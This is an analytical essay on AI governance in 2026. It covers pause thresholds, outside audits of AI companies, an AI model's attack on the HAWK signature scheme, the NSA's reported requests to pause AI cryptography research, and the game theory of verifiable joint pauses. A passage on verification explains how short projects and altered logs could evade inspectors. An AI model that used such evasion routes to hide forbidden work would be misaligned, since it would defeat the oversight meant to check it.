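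A company may set a higher threshold because it bears the whole cost of a pause but only part of the harm from a disaster. If it would suffer 9 of the 99 units of harm, it has reason not to pause until the chance of danger exceeds 10%. Even honest managers could therefore set the threshold too high for everyone else.

False alarms can waste research time, though. A company with 20 thresholds, each with a 10% chance of being set off in error in a given year, would average two false alarms a year. If each one stopped work for six weeks, the company would lose 12 weeks a year, and its staff would soon want to raise the thresholds or ignore them. Approval fatigue could set in, as it does at checkpoints.

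A low trigger is easier to accept when it requires only a small response. The biology company could start monthly testing when models reached 8-hour projects, call a committee meeting at 16 hours, and stop at 32 unless the committee had approved a containment plan. At a three-month doubling time, the committee would have three months before the stop and another three before models reached 64 hours. A false alarm at the lowest level would lead only to a few extra tests. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added an earlier tier with a similar purpose, called "tracked capability levels", in some domains.

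### Who judges whether a threshold has been reached

In all three frameworks, the company decides whether it has reached its own threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that companies with so much to gain from continuing should not make this decision. It reports that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement.

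Anthropic's policy makes outside review mandatory once the company itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs checking. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that helps govern the company can ask for a review sooner, but had not done so for the August report.

METR's work shows how much an audit can add. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had hardly accelerated apart from one jump. Including the unreleased models made the acceleration visible, but only a reviewer with inside access could do that. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public risk report understated the acceleration. It also reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models.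 Reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its findings. The audit may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis. Securities law may also have mattered, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can be sued, while nobody can enforce a voluntary safety policy.

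Anthropic redacted some non-public information, as it had reserved the right to do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods from the public, but a weaker one for withholding forecasts, because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, and outsiders can't assess that without the forecasts.

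Audits also take time. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date it covered. A capability that doubles every three months would have more than doubled by then. Amodei has proposed a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to employees', and let regulators block training as well as releases. Permanent evaluators could notice sooner that a model had crossed a threshold, and regulators could act on their findings even if the company disagreed about the threshold.

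## The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research and the problem of rivals

AI companies had reason in 2026 to stop and think about their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, because publishing a way to break a widely used system cannot be undone. Reporters say several companies paused this research in the autumn, though the companies have confirmed less than that. A pause by American companies does not bind laboratories in other countries.

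### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or program comes from its supposed sender. Its designers, some at Leiden University, meant it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

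Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours to find, develop and verify an attack that halved HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly advised on managing the project.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using the scheme yet, so Anthropic could release a full description and working code without endangering anyone. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the code targeted only the smallest version of HAWK.

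In a second project, Claude took about a week to find an attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see that it worked.

People also kept the AES loop going when it might have stopped. At first Claude repeatedly concluded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher sent several messages telling it to look for something worth publishing.

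At the end of its July report, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness in a system that people rely on, and said the answer would need input from universities, government and industry. It planned an academic workshop on AI and cryptography for the following weeks. Anthropic was trying to have this discussion in advance, but there was little time for it.

### What the companies have confirmed

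*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks with the US government had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. Reuters reports pauses at Anthropic since October, at Google since November, and at OpenAI, at the NSA's request. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

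The request sounds narrower in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises reporting by Heise and the *Financial Times*. It describes a request to continue the research only through tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency.

The public learned of this in a confusing order. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies almost certainly had cryptographic discoveries they had not disclosed, and rumours spread. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical papers about some of the newer encryption standards. The papers had no practical consequences for systems in use and did not contain the discoveries that had worried the NSA.

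On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to new encryption, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Bitcoin's price plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

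Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. It settles some of the facts:

| Confirmed by the companies or officials | Reported by journalists |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models at both companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Talks with the government began in the summer |
| The companies promptly told the US government | The NSA asked for a pause, or for work only in small teams |
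| They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused the research |
| The weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public | Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work |

Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

The joint statement does not announce a pause. It defends testing models for cryptographic ability as good practice, in the present tense, so at least some testing probably continues. There could still be a partial pause, in which most researchers stopped and a small team carried on. If Reuters is right, three companies have in effect observed an undeclared moratorium. It is certain only that two companies are withholding what they found.

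It is also uncertain how close the research came to causing harm. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This account may fit the joint statement, since a company can find a weakness without having a practical attack. If so, the companies stopped at an earlier stage than the influenza researchers of 2012.

### What the time is for

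The companies and the government want time to move computer systems to post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The companies say that the new standards do not share the weaknesses their models found. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

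Other organisations will take much longer. American and British authorities have set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cites a slower British timetable, with large organisations planning their move by 2028 and finishing it by 2035.

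One reason for the delay is that many organisations don't know everywhere they use encryption. The NSA's checklist therefore starts with an inventory. Some devices also have the old methods built into their hardware and may need replacing.

Even a fast migration can't protect encrypted data that has already been copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If someone copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2025, new encryption in 2027 would not make that copy any safer. The copying can't be undone, so the data is protected only for as long as nobody can break the old encryption.

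Very little of this time is for deliberation. In 1974 scientists needed months to work out whether there was a hazard and how to contain it. In 2026 the authorities already agree on the remedy, and the time is for inventories, software updates and new hardware. The joint statement sets no date or procedure for deciding the separate question of whether companies should keep using their best models to look for weaknesses.

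### The dispute over secrecy

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so less research would weaken the grounds for that trust. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her in support of continued testing.

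Her distinction between disclosure and discovery works well as long as a company can keep a discovery secret. If intelligence officials are right that China could steal the results, every new discovery adds to what it could take. That is an argument for pausing the research itself, though a weaker one if a rival could soon make the same discovery without stealing anything.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wants the findings published so that independent experts can analyse them. He thinks other researchers could soon reproduce them with unrestricted AI, and that some may already have done so. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who worked at Apple and Cloudflare, also sees signs that others could reproduce the results, but he thinks temporary secrecy gives defenders time and reduces the potential harm. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026) relays both views from *The Wall Street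 Journal*.

Schneier and Sullivan agree that the secret won't last, so they disagree mostly about whether a short delay is worth having, which depends on who could use the method and when. Secrecy still keeps the method from ordinary criminals if only one well-funded government has rediscovered it, but once criminals have it, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from understanding the danger. Defenders can start replacing old encryption without the method, but they need to know which systems to replace first.

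The events of late November show that secrecy has drawbacks too. The theoretical papers were harmless, yet Anthropic kept them confidential for weeks while outside cryptographers and the government reviewed drafts. An outsider who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, and by the next morning somebody had unscrambled it. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Elliot Glazer, who called the secrecy shameful and blamed it for unnecessary panic.

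That episode is a poor test of secrecy about real weaknesses, because Anthropic had nothing dangerous to hide in those papers. But it suggests that sharing a secret with more reviewers makes a leak more likely, even if the leak reveals only a title. A company that wants broad advice before it publishes has to accept some risk of a leak.

More than 20 cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend, urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. A company could publish much of this without revealing a working attack. Defenders would learn which systems to move to, and outsiders would get some idea of how fast the models were improving. The main difficulty is that attackers could use a list of systems that resisted attack to guess which ones did not.

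### How 2026 differs from 1974–1975

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | AI cryptography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the pause | A committee of scientists, several of whom did the work themselves | The NSA, according to press reports |
| Who knew the details | Anyone who read the scientific journals | The companies, the US government and people they had briefed |
| Who could join the debate | Scientists in the field, with reporters present; the public later, at an NIH hearing | Mainly the companies and officials; outsiders could only discuss the warnings |
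| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Publication of the methods; reportedly also much of the research |
| What would end it | A better assessment of the hazards or a way to contain them | No published condition |

Berg's committee gave up experiments that its own members could have done, which made the request more credible. The NSA, by contrast, could benefit from a weakness that only it and a few companies understand, because it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American government systems. Under the arrangement HeadTopics described, the remaining researchers would report closely to an agency with that interest. But the NSA also told everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, which would make the weaknesses less useful for spying. This public advice is evidence that it took its defensive role seriously.

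The 2026 pause was easier to arrange because it involved fewer participants. Three companies could stop without a conference, a published letter or the consent of laboratories around the world. But hardly any outsiders could raise concerns as Pollack had, because a researcher in a closed team that coordinates with an intelligence agency can't describe the work to a class the way Mertz did.

Most experts in 2026 couldn't judge how serious the hazard was. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been briefed and called it "a big deal", but said he couldn't yet give all the details, so readers had to decide whether to believe him and the government.

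Unlike the influenza researchers of 2012, the companies are withholding their methods. A mathematical experiment becomes dangerous when the wrong person learns the result, whereas an influenza virus can also escape from a laboratory and infect people. Withholding publication and restricting access therefore address the hazard more directly than stopping the experiments would.

A greater weakness is that the pause has no end condition. Completing the migration is an obvious candidate, since the pause is meant to buy time for it, but the two companies expect to finish years before most other organisations. Migration might also leave systems exposed. Anthropic's models have already worked on the mathematics behind the new standards, and the company said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one of the structures those standards use. If a later model finds a practical weakness there,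 people will need more time and will have fewer alternatives ready.

### How long a company can pause alone

A company that pauses alone loses some of its lead over rivals that continue. If the lead is *G* months and the pause lasts *P* months, the remaining lead is *G* − *P*, assuming that rivals advance at the pace the company would have kept. If *P* is smaller than *G*, the company is still ahead when it resumes, and no rival has reached the dangerous result during the pause.

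The widest group of rivals consists of people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2026 the best of these were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. No exact figure would hold for every ability, so the table uses a lead of six months as its central case and shows a shorter and a longer one:

| Length of the pause | Lead left if *G* = 3 months | If *G* = 6 months | If *G* = 9 months |
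|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, the minimum delay Anthropic announced for its next model | 1.6 months | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 60 days, the H5N1 pause as announced | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| Seven months, from the Berg letter to Asilomar | 4 months behind | 1 month behind | 2 months |
| A year, the H5N1 pause as it turned out | 9 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |

A company with a six-month lead could pause for as long as the H5N1 researchers planned to without falling behind its rivals, but not for as long as they actually did. Six months is also slightly less than the time scientists took before Asilomar.

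The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, so the companies' lead may be longer. If those models were three months ahead of the released ones, the lead over open-weight models would be nine months. If the companies found the weaknesses in August, that lead would run out in May 2027, at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI might finish moving their own systems. An organisation that met the 2031 goal would finish about 44 months after that. August is a guess, because the companies have not published exact discovery dates, but moving it by a few months would hardly change the result for other organisations.

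Secrecy could therefore last long enough to complete the most urgent part of the migration, but very little of the rest. Lengthening the pause would not change this, because the companies will lose their lead over rivals whether or not they resume their research. They would do better to use the time for migrating the systems where a break would do the most damage.

This calculation assumes that rivals have to make the discovery themselves. If one of them steals the results, *G* falls to zero. The warnings may also shorten *G*, because rivals can infer from them that there is something to find, even if not where. The NSA presumably accepted that risk because it could not get thousands of organisations to hurry without giving a reason.

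The leading American companies have much smaller leads over one another. Anthropic and OpenAI made their findings separately, and both date them to "recent months". If Anthropic alone had paused for seven months, OpenAI would very likely have found a cryptographic weakness itself before the pause ended. A pause would be of little use unless these companies paused together, which may be why the NSA approached more than one of them.

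A company nevertheless gives up less by pausing cryptography research than by pausing AI development, because it can still train better models for everything else. When it resumes, it may recover the lost work quickly, since the HAWK attack took only 60 hours. But progress in general models also makes the pause less protective. Each new model could be better at cryptography even if nobody trained it for that purpose, and a user might then find the weaknesses the company had decided not to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models for this reason.

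### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic offered to pause advanced AI development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An offer like this can change what rivals do if they would also prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop.

Suppose that a company values a joint pause at 10 and continued competition at 4. Pausing alone is worth 0 because the rival takes the lead, and continuing while the rival pauses is worth 8. If *v* is the probability that the rival really stops, pausing has an expected value of 10*v*, while continuing is worth 8*v* + 4(1 − *v*). Pausing is better when

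10*v* > 4 + 4*v*, or *v* > 2/3.

The company would pause if it was more than 67% sure that its rival would pause too. Verification could provide that confidence, and neither side would have to give up anything until verification existed.

The offer is less effective if winning the race is worth more than stopping it. If continuing while the rival pauses is worth 12 instead of 8, continuing is the better choice whatever the value of *v*. Each company would then want its rival to accept the agreement but would cheat if it could. Verification would help only if it led to a penalty or exposed the cheating soon enough for the other company to resume before falling far behind.

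A company could hide forbidden work more easily if the work took less time. Suppose inspectors visit a computing centre at one random moment each month and have a 30% chance of recognising a forbidden project if it is running. A three-month training run would be under way during three visits, so their chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A 60-hour project like the HAWK attack would run for about a twelfth of a month, so their chance of catching it would be about 2.5%.

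Inspectors who could read complete logs would do much better, if the company had not altered the logs. But $100,000 of computing is tiny for a large AI company and could pass for ordinary use of a model. A treaty that limits training by tracking large groups of chips would not detect it. A pause in cryptography research is therefore harder to verify than the pause in AI development that Anthropic had in mind, because people can do the research with existing models.

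The easiest criticism of the offer is that it requires no sacrifice from Anthropic. If verification is years away, the company can support a pause in principle and carry on at full speed. It has also not said who would decide whether other developers had verifiably stopped, and a company that wants to continue could always ask for more evidence. People who think the danger is already serious can also object that a dangerous project does not become safer when a competitor does it too.

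Anthropic answers that a lone pause would achieve much less. The calculation above supports this for long pauses, since other companies would soon reach the same point, possibly with less care, but it does not justify waiting for an agreement before taking short ones. Anthropic accepted this in November when it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks without requiring other companies to do the same.

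The offer would be more convincing if the company also helped meet some of the conditions it had set. For example, it could let outside inspectors test verification methods on its own training runs and publish what the methods missed. A rival could then see what it would be agreeing to, and critics could see whether the obstacle was verification or a lack of willingness.

### Orders and promises

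Governments can solve part of the problem by making everyone under their authority stop at once. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The order took effect without any agreement among competitors, but it applied only to Anthropic, so rivals could keep selling their models during the 19 days before Anthropic restored its own on 1 July.

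Withdrawing a model also affects the people who use it for defence. In June the NSA's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, lost access to Mythos. The timing suggests a connection with the order. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the teams' authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected defenders. By June the programme had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A withdrawal need not stop Anthropic from using the model in its own laboratory, so it may interrupt outside defenders more than the research.

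According to Axios, the request to limit GPT-5.6 later that month was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request probably put more pressure on the company than the wording suggested. The same applies to the NSA's requests in the autumn. A company may call its compliance voluntary and still suspect that refusing would lead to an order.

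VandeHei reports that the NSA has also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Private requests are fast, and they keep attackers from learning what the government is worried about. But outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors equally or whether a company has exaggerated a danger to hold back a rival. The companies also have no public rule to cite when they think a request is unreasonable.

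The White House Accord of September 2026 is an example of voluntary commitments by the companies. On 5 December the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called on them to act responsibly and in the best interest of the American people and the world. Caputo and colleagues quote him as saying that the companies had committed to this in the accord. Such a commitment gives officials something to appeal to in situations nobody foresaw, like the cryptography findings. But two companies could both believe they were acting responsibly while one published a weakness and the other kept it secret.

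An order is more useful when officials know exactly what has to stop and can tell whether it has. In June, they could name two models. "Research that might weaken encryption" is much harder to define, because it could include improving a model's general mathematics. For work like that, a request worked out with the researchers may cover the hazard better than a hastily written order, even though the companies could break it more easily.

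Neither an American order nor a promise made at the White House stops a laboratory in China. Export controls can keep an American model from foreign users, but they can't prevent foreign researchers from discovering the same mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. An American pause can therefore last only as long as the American lead, unless China joins it.
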